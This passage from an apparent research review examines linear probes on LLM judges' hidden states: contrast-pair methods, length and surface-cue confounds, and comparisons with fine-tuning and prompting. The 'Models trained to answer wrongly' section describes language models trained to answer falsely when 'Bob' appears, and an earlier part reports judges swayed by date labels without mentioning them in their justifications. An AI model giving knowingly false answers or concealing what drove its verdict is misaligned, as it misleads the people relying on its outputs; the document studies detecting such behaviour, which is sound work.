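To prevent this, Laurito and colleagues average the two hidden states in each contrast pair and group similar averages into clusters. They then centre and rescale the states within each cluster, separately for each answer. If the clusters correspond to the two words, centring subtracts 7 from the Banana shifts and 3 from the Shed shifts, which removes the word's effect. They apply this cluster normalisation only to the training data, because new examples may not fit the old clusters.

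The table shows the accuracy on sentiment for Mistral-7B:

| Distraction | Probe | Ordinary centring | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% |
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |

Cluster normalisation helped greatly when the distraction was random words, but it barely improved PCA when the prompt contained Alice's opinion. The PCA result is the most relevant to judging, because the judge's unsupervised probe uses PCA and a stated opinion is a realistic distraction. Alice's opinion also had less effect overall than in the original experiments. On Mistral-7B, only a few CCS runs tracked her opinion, although most runs classified sentiment at near-chance accuracy.

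In text comparisons, cluster normalisation might even remove the preference. The preference is supposed to cancel out of the averages, since one of the two answers is right and the other wrong. But the model may already have represented "Choice 1 is better" before it reads the digit, which would be the same in both copies. If the clusters separated the comparisons in which Choice 1 is better from the others, centring within each cluster would remove the preference. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires the averages to contain no information about the target, and think this holds in practice.

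Maiya worked on both cluster normalisation and the later study of LLM judges, which uses ordinary centring. In the later study, Maiya and colleagues say that a fundamental limitation of probing is the effect of prompts that simulate a different quality of knowledge.

### What could play Alice's part in a comparison

In a text comparison, the closest equivalent to Alice is a stated opinion, such as a user's remark that the first answer looks better. Labels on the texts might have a similar effect. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges saw one answer labelled as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950. Swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts on creative writing by 16 percentage points towards the answer labelled 2025, and a Gemini model's by 4. Judges also favoured texts attributed to experts most, then those attributed to people in general, then those attributed to language models. They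 never mentioned the labels in their written justifications. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports larger shifts on creative writing than on factual questions. Neither study used probes, but a label that changes the verdict must also affect the hidden states.

A difference in length between the two texts can occur without any special prompt, and it can be a strong cue. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that always picking the shorter text is right for 80% of LLMBar's adversarial pairs. A mixture of topics could also be a distraction if the digit's effect differs between, say, sports reports and political news.

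No published study appears to have planted such a feature in comparisons of text quality and then tested contrast-pair probes. The closest is an experiment by Canavan and colleagues on maths problems. They gave Llama 3.1 8B two solutions, one correct and one incorrect, followed by the claim that the first was more correct. Each contrast pair contained this text twice, once with the claim labelled true and once with it labelled false. In one version, they added that "a professor said the answer is" one of the two results, chosen at random. In the others, they changed one solution's punctuation or tense.

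The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most lost less than 5 points when the punctuation was altered and less than 2 when the tense was altered. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve PCA or CCS when the professor's opinion was included. The methods included prompting as well as probes, so reading the model's output would not avoid the problem. Unlike Maiya and colleagues' work, the experiment used a model without chat training and problems with objective answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to judging essays or summaries.

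Canavan and colleagues also tested what happens when the data contain two meaningful features and the prompt asks about the less prominent one. They used political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, almost every method, including ordinary PCA, produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Combining many principal components avoided this problem, but was not reliable across their other tests.

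In text comparisons, such as those using the six qualities rated in HANNA, the strongest direction could easily be an overall impression of quality. PCA could then find that impression whichever quality the prompt names. The direction would still score well, because good stories tend to get high ratings for several qualities. A better test would use only pairs in which the qualities conflict, for example where one story is more coherent and the other more surprising.

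The opposite problem occurs when the model's representation of quality doesn't include the desired preference. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a set of poem pairs in which the better poem is defined as the one that mentions the sun. A method that searches for labels the model can predict from one another did no better than chance with Llama 70B. That method isn't a probe, but PCA would have the same problem. A researcher who wants to reproduce unusual standards needs labels or a description of them.

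*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the same ambiguity exists outside hidden states, since comparison data alone cannot separate a text's quality from a judge's presentation preferences. Separating them requires an assumption, some trusted labels, or control over how the texts are presented. The same options are available for probes. For example, a researcher could give the model plain and formatted versions of the same text and check whether the probe's output changes.

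Maiya and colleagues' unsupervised probes found similar directions in six datasets, which is the best evidence that ordinary text comparisons mostly avoid these failures. A distraction specific to one dataset couldn't explain this similarity, but the model's expectation of the reply could. The datasets contained no planted opinions, so the results don't show how the probes would behave if a user stated one.

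### Models trained to answer wrongly

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* offers a more demanding test, using models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" and incorrectly when it contains "Bob", for example by accepting a sum whose first digit is one too high.

The main test fitted probes on easy questions with Alice's name and applied them to hard questions with Bob's. It measured the share of the gap between wrong and right answers that each probe recovered:

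$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

Probes trained on Bob's errors set the floor, an average AUROC of 0.53, and probes trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts set the ceiling, 0.87. Logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 75% of the gap, reaching 0.79, while PCA and CCS each recovered 54%. This is evidence for unsupervised probes, since they found a feature that stayed closer to the truth when the model's output didn't.

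But PCA and CCS should also be able to use questions nobody can label. When the researchers fitted them on all the data, including Bob's prompts, PCA recovered only 36% of the gap and CCS 15%. This is probably because the name introduced a competing feature, which was whether an answer was the one the model had learned to give for Bob. Choosing the data carefully may therefore matter as much as not needing labels.

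PCA also failed when the prompts varied. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 59% of the gap when every question used one template, but only 6% when the questions used a mixture of at least ten. Logistic regression on contrast pairs dropped only from 87% to 83%. When all the varied prompts ended with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?", PCA recovered 64%. Maiya and colleagues' prompts have similar endings, which probably helps, but the quality being judged varies within the text-quality datasets. Burns and colleagues also used several templates, but centred the hidden states separately for each one. A researcher could likewise centre them separately for each quality, such as coherence or relevance.

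The choice of layer mattered more for supervised probes. In the middle layers, they usually still gave correct answers in Bob's contexts, but in later layers their answers sometimes matched the model's wrong output. This rarely happened with PCA and CCS. The result is a reason for caution about reading a judge's last layer, as Maiya and colleagues did, at least with a supervised probe.

### Checking a probe for contradictions

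Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, check whether a CCS probe gives compatible answers to opposite statements. They pair a safe statement with a harmful one, often its negation, and follow each with "Yes" or "No". If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probe's values for the safe statement with each answer, and $\bar p^+$ and $\bar p^-$ are those for the harmful one, their contradiction index is

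$$CI = p^+\,\bar p^+ + p^-\,\bar p^-$$

If the probe gives "Yes" 0.85 for one statement and 0.88 for its opposite, with "No" at 0.15 and 0.12, the index is about 0.77. If the "Yes" values are 0.92 and 0.14, with "No" at 0.08 and 0.86, the index is about 0.20. A second measure, polar consistency, compares the "Yes" value for one statement with the "No" value for the other.

Sadiekh and colleagues' method tests a probe without improving it. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average in models with at least 2 billion parameters. By comparison, the index differed by 0.07 between direct negations and a mixed set that included rephrased opposites. The probes therefore responded to the negation and not just to an extra word.

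For text comparisons, the natural equivalent is to swap the two texts and check whether the probe's choice moves with them. This would expose a probe that always follows the first position, or one that follows an instruction such as "Alice prefers Choice 1" that stays in place during the swap. A probe that favors the longer text would still pass. If it gives that text 0.9 in both orders, its contradiction index is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, which looks excellent even if the shorter text is better.

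## Controls for length and other surface cues

To test whether a probe relies on length, a researcher has to remove length from the data or hold it constant. Mukherjee and Sitaram tried both, with 50 open-weight judges and eight benchmarks of pairwise comparisons. Their probes matched the labels more often than the judges' verdicts did on every benchmark. On LLMBar, part of this advantage remained after they removed length and other surface cues. But the probes had a large advantage over order averaging on only two benchmarks, and length alone predicts most of the labels on both.

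### Reading the judge before it answers

Mukherjee and Sitaram record the judge's hidden states just before it gives its verdict and average over both orders of the texts. They don't use contrast pairs, where the states are recorded after a supplied answer, and all of their probes need labels.

They fitted two kinds of probe. The lens probe uses the logit lens, which calculates the verdict the model would give if it stopped at a middle layer. This produces one number per layer, and logistic regression combines them, so the probe for a 40-layer judge has 40 weights and a constant. The hidden-state probe compresses the hidden states to 48 numbers with PCA and fits logistic regression to those. It usually did better, since the lens keeps only the part of each hidden state that bears on the answer tokens.

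Using both orders matters when testing a probe as well as when fitting it. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the paper, in which a small network reading hidden states picked the human-preferred reply 95.2% of the time. The test used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between chatbot replies, and always put the preferred reply first. When Kirin averaged over both orders, the accuracy was 64.7%. A linear probe had scored 84.5% on examples derived from its own training pairs, but it scored 61.5% on separate pairs.

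### Results on adversarial LLMBar

On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer usually looks better, the order-averaged verdicts were right 45.6% of the time, and 72% of the judges scored below chance. On the benchmark's easy pairs, the same judges had a median accuracy of 89%. The lens probe reached 75.8% on the adversarial pairs, and the hidden-state probe 84.6%.

Unlike Maiya and colleagues, Mukherjee and Sitaram also trained their probes on adversarial pairs, repeatedly fitting a probe on four fifths of the pairs and testing it on the rest. The probes could therefore have learned to pick the shorter answer. That rule alone scores 79.9%, better than the lens probe and less than five points below the hidden-state probe.

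A probe could also learn to reverse the judge's verdicts, which would make it right on 70% of the adversarial pairs if the judge is right on only 30%. But this can't explain most of the gain, because a probe limited to the final layer reached only 58.2%, and the rest of the gain came from earlier layers.

### Regressing out surface cues

To find out how much the probes depended on surface cues, Mukherjee and Sitaram regressed out nine of them, including length, position, headings, lists and digits. To regress out a cue, one predicts each of the probe's inputs from the cue and keeps only the error. If $h$ is an input and $c$ is the difference in length between the two texts, linear regression finds the values of $a$ and $b$ for which $a + bc$ best fits $h$. The probe then receives

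$$r = h - (a + bc)$$

For example, if $h$ tends to rise by 0.02 for every extra token, a difference of 100 tokens raises it by 2, and the regression subtracts that 2. With nine cues, the regression has nine terms like $bc$.

| Inputs to the probe | Lens probe | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.8% | 84.6% |
| Surface cues regressed out | 61.0% | 68.6% |
| Surface cues regressed out, labels shuffled | 50.0% | 50.7% |

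With surface cues controlled for, the probes lost much of their advantage for all 50 judges but stayed well above the shuffled-label control. Length was the main cue. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared regressing out length alone with regressing out all nine cues on four benchmarks, and the accuracy was nearly the same.

Regressing out a cue can remove part of a genuine judgement of quality. In LLMBar, for example, the better answer is usually shorter, so a judgement of quality would correlate with length.

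The regression can also remove too little, if the hidden state represents the cue in a different form from the one the researchers measured. Suppose $h$ is 1 when the first text is longer and −1 when it is shorter, and six comparisons have length differences $c$ of 10, 20, 90, −10, −20 and −90 tokens. The best fit is $h \approx 0.014c$. Subtracting it leaves 0.86, 0.72 and −0.26 for the first three comparisons, and the opposite values for the other three. The sign still identifies the longer text in four of the six. If the shorter text is always better, a probe could score 67% after the regression without any information about quality.

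Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, also warn that removal can be incomplete. They show that with flexible classifiers such as decision trees, the regression can even add information about the cue to the inputs. In an extreme test, they regressed out the label they were trying to predict, which should have made prediction harder. Instead, a decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98. Logistic regression did worse, as expected, so this problem probably doesn't affect Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes.

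The shuffled-label control can't rule out leftover information about length, because shuffling also breaks the link between length and the label. It shows only that the procedure doesn't produce high scores when the labels are random. The test on a subset of LLMBar balanced for length is a better check. On that subset, the probe was right 68.4% of the time and the order-averaged verdict 48.2%. This result doesn't depend on the regression, so it is the best evidence that the hidden states contain information about the right answer besides its length.

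Neither check covers unmeasured cues. In LLMBar's largest adversarial subset, a weaker model wrote the right answer and a stronger model wrote the wrong one, so a probe trained on these pairs could learn to recognise the weaker model's style. Training the probe on three of the four adversarial subsets and testing it on the fourth would partly check for this.

### Results by benchmark

The table gives the average accuracy of the 50 judges in percent. The second column shows how well a classifier does given only the lengths of the texts.

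| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, one order | Order-averaged verdict | Lens probe | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77 | 69.0 | 81.5 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 59 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
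| JudgeBench | 52 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 51 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 55.5 |

Mukherjee and Sitaram's main result is that the lens probe beat the verdict from one order by 11.7 points on average. The average gain was positive in all 21 model families and larger for weak judges. The weakest quarter of judges rose from about 50% to 65%.

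Order averaging is a fairer baseline because it needs no labels and takes the same two passes through the model. The lens probe beat it by 6.9 points on average, but most of that gain came from RewardBench 2 and LLMBar. On the other six benchmarks, the average gain was about 1.5 points for the lens probe and 2.5 for the hidden-state probe. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, the lens probe did slightly worse than order averaging.

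### The surface-confound score

Mukherjee and Sitaram call the accuracy of the length-only classifier the surface-confound score, and propose using it to decide whether a probe is worth fitting. Across the eight benchmarks, its rank correlation with the lens probe's gain over the one-order verdict was 0.90. The table gives its rank correlation with the gain over order averaging. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using order averaging when the score is below 0.75 and a probe otherwise. Computing the score requires a few labelled comparisons, as does fitting the probe.

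Mukherjee and Sitaram computed the correlation over only eight benchmarks, although it stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 when they left out any one of them. A second run with a different random seed gave 0.95, but it used the same eight benchmarks, which they also used to choose the threshold.

Length could also explain the correlation. A probe fitted to a benchmark's own labels can pick up length, so the better length predicts the labels, the higher the probe will score, whether or not the hidden states contain any information about quality. One could separate the two explanations by checking whether the score also predicts the gain that remains after regressing out length. On RewardBench 2, which has the highest score, the remaining accuracy was only 8.6 points above the shuffled-label control, less than on LLMBar.

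The 96% for RewardBench 2 is surprising. Mukherjee and Sitaram write that its creators built it so that length predicts the label, but Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe no such intention in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark covers factual questions, maths, safety and other tasks, so one rule about length seems unlikely to work for all of them. Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, and Mukherjee and Sitaram don't explain how they turned these into pairs. That step could have introduced the length cue.

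The missing gains on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF are consistent with the score, since length hardly predicts the labels on either. In *JudgeBench* (2024), both answers in a pair come from the same model, and correct answers average 562 tokens while incorrect ones average 561. But the difficulty of JudgeBench's questions could also explain the missing gain there. If a judge can't work out which answer is correct, its hidden states may contain nothing for a probe to find.

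On HH-RLHF, noisy labels could be the reason. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) cites about 63% agreement between the dataset's human raters. A probe could score higher than this, although the paper treats it as a rough ceiling. Under the simple model applied to MT-Bench earlier, raters who agree 63% of the time each pick the better answer about 75% of the time, so a perfect judge would match about 75% of the labels. Label noise would still shrink any gain, as it seems to have done in *JudgeBreak*.

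Other probes did somewhat better on HH-RLHF. Kirin's linear probe, trained on 32,000 pairs, scored 61.5%, while always choosing the longer reply scored 51.8%. Galatolo and Beloucif's probes reached 57% to 62% with 500 labels, while the five models they prompted as judges were right only 47% to 51% of the time. Someone relying on the surface-confound score would not have used a probe here. That may still have been a reasonable choice, because Mukherjee and Sitaram reached 58.2% with order averaging alone. They present the score as a test for one source of error, and it also correctly predicted that probes would not help judges that rate one text at a time.

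### New judges and new benchmarks

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested whether a lens probe works on a judge it was not trained on. For each judge, they fitted a probe to the other 49 and applied it to that judge. On LLMBar, the probe beat the judge's verdict by 7.7 points on average, and did so for 78% of the judges. Probes fitted to each judge separately gained far more, 27.5 points, so much of what those probes learn is specific to one judge. The transferred probe was 0.7 points worse than the verdict on JudgeBench and 3.1 points worse on RewardBench 2. Adding length to the inputs raised the gain on LLMBar to 32.2 points, but they attribute most of that to length.

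Probes mostly failed to transfer between benchmarks. When tested on a benchmark they had not been trained on, they beat the verdict on only one of the eight benchmarks, though a version that pooled several datasets gained about 3 points. A probe trained on LLMBar scored 29 points lower than the verdict on RewardBench 2. The verdicts there were right 62% to 68% of the time, so the probe must have been well below chance.

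A probe that had learned nothing useful would have scored about 50%. A much lower score suggests that the probe relied on a cue whose link to the right answer is reversed in RewardBench 2. Length is the obvious candidate if longer answers tend to be right in that benchmark, but Mukherjee and Sitaram don't report whether they do. The failure makes the 84.6% on LLMBar weaker evidence that probes detect quality in general. Maiya and colleagues' unsupervised probes, which had no labels from which to learn such a cue, transferred much better.

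### Probes against fine-tuning

Maiya and colleagues found that supervised probes beat Gemma 2 judges fine-tuned on the same 5,000 labels. Newer comparisons have had mixed results. In the table, Nectar and UltraFeedback are two more sets of chatbot answers with preference labels, and all scores are accuracies in percent.

| Study | Test data | Labels | Fine-tuning method | Judge before training | Probe | Fine-tuned model |
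|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and Sitaram | Four benchmarks together | 3,349 | All weights | 70.0 | 75.3 | 65.9 |
| Mukherjee and Sitaram | LLMBar | 256 | LoRA | 43.7 | 77.4 | 88.1 |
| Mukherjee and Sitaram | JudgeBench | 256 | LoRA | 54.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| Mukherjee and Sitaram | PKU-SafeRLHF | 256 | LoRA | 66.7 | 59.2 | 75.3 |
| Galatolo and Beloucif | HH-RLHF | 500 | LoRA | 49.6 | 57.7 | 56.5 |
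| Galatolo and Beloucif | Nectar | 500 | LoRA | 49.8 | 75.3 | 85.5 |
| Galatolo and Beloucif | UltraFeedback | 500 | LoRA | 50.2 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The first row concerns Mistral-Small-24B, which Mukherjee and Sitaram fine-tuned for three passes over the labels using default settings, without searching for better ones. The training mainly taught the judge to answer in the required format, and its accuracy on safety comparisons fell from 71.6% to 56.9%. That drop accounts for more than half of the probe's lead. By the reported percentages, the probe got about 55 more of the 590 test comparisons right than the fine-tuned judge did, and about 31 of those were safety comparisons.

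The probe's gain over the original judge was smaller, at about 31 comparisons, and about 24 of those came from RewardBench 2, where length is a strong cue. The result therefore shows that this fine-tuning recipe worked badly but, as the researchers say, not that probes beat fine-tuning in general.

LoRA averaged 72.4% over the three benchmarks and four judges, compared with 63.4% for the lens probe and 55.0% for the original verdicts. In Galatolo and Beloucif's tests, on the small model Qwen 3 0.6B, the probe scored higher on two datasets and LoRA scored ten points higher on the third.

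These results weaken Maiya and colleagues' explanation that fine-tuning needs many more labels than a probe, since LoRA beat the probe in several comparisons here with 500 labels or fewer. It seems more likely that their fine-tuning stopped too early. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Mukherjee and Sitaram used the weaker of their two probes for this comparison. LoRA, like a probe, can also learn on LLMBar that shorter answers win. Still, the 2025 result is best read as a comparison with one fine-tuning recipe.

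The probe still takes much less compute to train and much less space to store. For the 24B judge, it consists of 41 numbers, while full fine-tuning changes 23.6 billion. It also leaves the judge unchanged, so it can't damage the judge's other abilities.

Given 256 labels, the lens probe averaged 68.2% across four benchmarks, higher than three simpler alternatives. Telling the judge to ignore length and position gave 61.7%, order averaging gave 60.0%, and a majority vote over five sampled verdicts gave 58.1%. The probe's whole advantage came from LLMBar and RewardBench 2. On JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena, it scored 1 to 5 points lower than the alternatives.

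### Abstaining when unsure

A probe outputs a probability, and the further it is from 50%, the more confident the probe is. An evaluation system could accept the confident answers and send the rest to a person. Mukherjee and Sitaram measured how accuracy changes as the system answers a larger share of the comparisons, starting with those it is most confident about, and averaged the accuracy over all shares. On LLMBar, the average was 82.2% for the probe and 43.1% for the judge's verdicts when ranked by the judge's own confidence. On RewardBench 2, the averages were 92.1% and 74.4%. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, the verdicts did slightly better.

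Most of the probe's advantage comes from its higher overall accuracy. On RewardBench 2, the probe's average was 8 points above its overall accuracy, and the verdicts' average was 6 points above the overall accuracy of order averaging, so both kinds of confidence were useful. On LLMBar, however, the verdicts' average was lower than their overall accuracy, which means that the judges tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

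With a target of 90% accuracy, a policy based on the probe could decide every comparison in RewardBench 2 and 88% of those in the easy RewardBench set. It left every comparison in the hard, subjective benchmarks to people. This is sensible, but it limits how much work the method saves on the comparisons people find hardest.

### Labels for preference training

Developers also use judges to label data for preference training, which adjusts a model to favour the kind of answers people prefer. Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled the same comparisons separately using a judge's verdicts, a probe and the benchmark's human labels. They then trained a small model on each set of labels using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. Finally, they measured how often each trained model favoured the right answer in new comparisons.

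On LLMBar, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 46.3% when trained on the verdicts, 78.7% when trained on the probe's labels and 82.5% when trained on human labels. The probe's labels recovered about 90% of the difference between the verdicts and the human labels. For a model twice as large, the scores were 62.5%, 77.5% and 86.3%. On RewardBench 2, where the verdicts already worked well, the probe's labels added between 1 and 3 points, and one of the gains disappeared in a repeat run.

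The LLMBar test had only 80 comparisons, so the standard error of each score is around 5 points. More seriously, a model could score about 80% on it just by favouring shorter answers, and it could have learned to do that from either the probe's labels or the human labels. The test also measures which of two existing answers the model favours, so it doesn't show that the model writes better answers.

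Galatolo and Beloucif fitted probes to 500 human labels, used the probes to label up to 50,000 more pairs, and trained models on those pairs. On HH-RLHF, where length is a weak cue, these models beat models trained directly on the 500 human labels when an LLM, Qwen 2.5 14B, judged their answers. Its choices are weak evidence of what people would prefer, because in the same study the similarly sized Qwen 3 14B matched HH-RLHF's human labels only 47.2% of the time.

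## Probes that do without contrast pairs

The probes of Maiya and colleagues differ from a prompted verdict in that they read hidden states instead of output probabilities, and they take those states from contrast pairs. One could measure how much each difference contributes by fitting two probes to the same judge, comparisons and labels, one with contrast pairs and one without. None of the main studies of LLM judges appears to have done this. Mukherjee and Sitaram showed that a probe trained without contrast pairs can beat the verdict, but they did not show whether contrast pairs would have helped.

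### Ranking items one at a time

The closest experiment ranks items, such as countries by size or product reviews by how favourable they are. Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, adapted CCS to this task and tried two kinds of input. The first is a contrast pair, which asks whether one item ranks above another and ends once in "Yes" and once in "No". The second is a prompt about a single item, such as "The size of China is", followed by a placeholder whose hidden state represents the item.

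Single items need far fewer runs of the model. Eight items make 28 pairs, which with two endings each take 56 runs, compared with eight runs for the items alone. For 100 chatbot answers, the numbers would be 9,900 and 100. The pairing takes place afterwards, in the loss, which only needs the stored hidden states. The probe gives each item a score $f$ between 0 and 1, and one version of the loss for items A and B is

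$$L = \min\big\{\max(0,\, f(A) - f(B) + m),\ \max(0,\, f(B) - f(A) + m)\big\}$$

The margin $m$ is 0.2. Scores of 0.7 and 0.4 give 0.5 for the first term and 0 for the second, so the loss is 0. Scores of 0.55 and 0.50 give 0.25 and 0.15, so the loss is 0.15. The loss is therefore 0 only when the two scores differ by at least $m$, in either direction. Because each item has a single score, the ranking can't be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

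Any property that spreads the items out, including length, can satisfy this loss. Using single items may make this problem worse, because two separate texts can differ in topic and style. The two members of a contrast pair contain the same texts, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels topic and style. Stoehr and colleagues acknowledge the concern that CCS finds whichever feature is most prominent, but consider it less serious when the aim is only an accurate ranking.

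Stoehr and colleagues' probes outperformed prompting on DeBERTa (100 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million). The gap was narrower on MPT-7B, which has 7 billion. The best method overall used single items and a loss that compares three at a time. It beat the contrast-pair version, but the two differ in both input and loss. They also applied the original CCS loss to both kinds of input, which better isolates the effect of the input, but they show those scores only in charts and don't discuss the difference.

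They also scored each list in whichever direction fitted better. Under this rule, a random ordering of five reviews gets about 66% of the pairs right on average. The rule also hides an advantage of prompting, since a prompted model, unlike an unsupervised probe, indicates which end of the list is the top. Because the models are so small and none of the lists ranks texts by quality, the experiment provides little evidence about whether contrast pairs help an LLM judge.

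### What hidden states add to a score

Most later studies have the judge score one text at a time. In Haldar and colleagues' study, probes on the judges' hidden states usually matched expert ratings of SummEval summaries better than the judges' own scores did, although Gemma 3's scores matched the ratings of consistency better.

On fluency, the judges' scores had a negative Krippendorff's alpha. This measure of agreement is defined as

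$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between the two ratings of the same summary, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from all of them. The version used here counts a disagreement for more when the ratings are further apart.

Suppose the experts give nine of ten summaries a 5 and the tenth a 4. A stricter judge gives a 5 to two of the nine and a 4 to the other eight summaries. The two sources disagree on seven summaries, so $D_o$ is 0.7. The 20 ratings are 11 fives and 9 fours, so two chosen at random differ with probability 2 × 11 × 9 / (20 × 19) = 0.521. Alpha is then 1 − 0.7/0.521, or about −0.34, even though the judge never scored a summary above one that the experts rated higher. A probe could correct much of this disagreement by learning the experts' scale.

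The table shows how much this matters for each quality. It compares two probes that use the hidden state with one that Haldar and colleagues fitted only to the judge's probabilities for the five scores.

| Judge | Quality | Judge's score | Probe on score probabilities | Probe on full hidden state | Probe on selected features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Coherence | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.679 | 0.681 |
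| Gemma 3 | Consistency | 0.639 | 0.537 | 0.555 | 0.557 |
| Gemma 3 | Fluency | −0.419 | 0.380 | 0.581 | 0.558 |
| Gemma 3 | Relevance | 0.480 | 0.411 | 0.517 | 0.538 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Coherence | 0.590 | 0.521 | 0.679 | 0.683 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Consistency | 0.532 | 0.565 | 0.615 | 0.694 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Fluency | −0.106 | 0.392 | 0.587 | 0.600 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Relevance | 0.521 | 0.355 | 0.578 | 0.592 |

The gains are largest on fluency, but the coherence results are the clearest evidence that hidden states contain information the output doesn't. Fitting the score probabilities to the labels hardly changed Gemma 3's agreement on coherence and lowered Qwen 3.5's, while the hidden-state probe reached an agreement of 0.679 for both models.

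Gemma 3's agreement on consistency probably dropped because of the fitting and not the hidden states, since agreement dropped even further for the probe on score probabilities. Only 125 of the 1,280 training summaries had a consistency rating of 3 or lower, so there were few poor summaries to learn from.

Surface cues don't explain the gains either. A probe given 13 properties of the text, such as its length, punctuation and share of words absent from the article, scored only 0.138 on coherence and below zero on the other three qualities.

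The features in the last column come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. For Gemma 3, it turns 5,376 numbers into 16,384 features, of which about 45 are active on a typical prompt. Haldar and colleagues selected features that were active disproportionately often on either summaries rated 4 or 5 or summaries rated 3 or lower. This left 42 to 87 features per quality for Gemma 3, compared with 2 to 5 when they shuffled the ratings.

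A few dozen features thus predicted the ratings about as well as the full hidden state. Other features also contain useful information. On coherence, Gemma 3's probe still reached an alpha of 0.622 with the 72 active features that failed the selection test. It is also unclear what the selected features represent. Most of their automatically generated descriptions concern numbers, code or topics unrelated to evaluation, perhaps because the judge is about to output a number.

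The selected features differ between qualities. Haldar and colleagues selected features separately on two halves of the training data. In Gemma 3, the two sets overlapped by 86% when selected for the same quality and 62% when selected for different ones. In Qwen 3.5, the figures were 83% and 40%. This suggests that the hidden states contain more than an overall impression of a summary, which may be all that unsupervised probes picked up on datasets such as HANNA. But the features were selected using experts' ratings, which also differ between qualities, so some of the difference could come from the ratings.

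### Alternatives to a trained probe

A judge's output may contain enough information to make a probe unnecessary. Girrbach and colleagues compared four ways to score an answer on its own: a rating from 1 to 10, G-Eval's probability-weighted rating, the probability of "yes" when asked whether the answer is good, and a probe on the hidden state at the point where the judge would give its rating. They trained the probe on preferred and rejected answers from a dataset labelled by GPT-4. The table shows how often the preferred answer in a pair received the higher score, averaged over ten benchmarks.

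| Judge | Rating from 1 to 10 | Weighted rating | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | – | – | 73% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |

Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging, did not follow the prompts for the two middle methods. For Qwen 3, the weighted rating worked badly and the probe did much better, but asking a yes-or-no question worked as well as the probe. For Phi-4, the weighted rating worked as well as the probe. Neither the yes-or-no question nor the weighted rating needs labels.

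Even these averages may be too favourable to the probes. Phi-4's probe scored 88% on JudgeBench and 84% on MT-Bench, 19 and 17 points above the weighted rating. On the other eight benchmarks, it averaged 79%, below the weighted rating's 83%. The JudgeBench result is especially surprising because the hidden-state probes of Mukherjee and Sitaram averaged only 54.8% there, although they were trained on JudgeBench's own labels and given both answers together. The designs of the two studies don't obviously explain so large a difference.

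The probes did worse at reproducing individual ratings than at choosing between answers. Phi-4's probe had an average correlation of 0.46 with ratings from people and GPT-4, compared with 0.59 for both the plain and the weighted rating. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training the probe to separate good answers from bad ones pushed its scores towards the extremes. Haldar and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting their probes to all five levels of the scale.

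Another option is to combine the scores that the model would give at different layers. *Beyond the Surface* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that middle and upper layers often match human judgements better than the last layer. Its method, LAGER, combines the logits of the score tokens (the raw values that a model converts into probabilities) across layers and calculates an expected score. On three benchmarks, FLASK, HelpSteer and BiGGen Bench, LAGER improved the rank correlation with the reference ratings by up to 7.5% over the best alternative, without changing the judge.

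Averaging over layers helps less when all the layers have the same bias. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, Mukherjee and Sitaram got 46.1% from such an average and 45.6% from the order-averaged verdict. Untrained readings from individual layers were wrong at every depth, so averaging had no good signal to recover. Only a trained probe did well on those pairs.

### Learning from another model's scores

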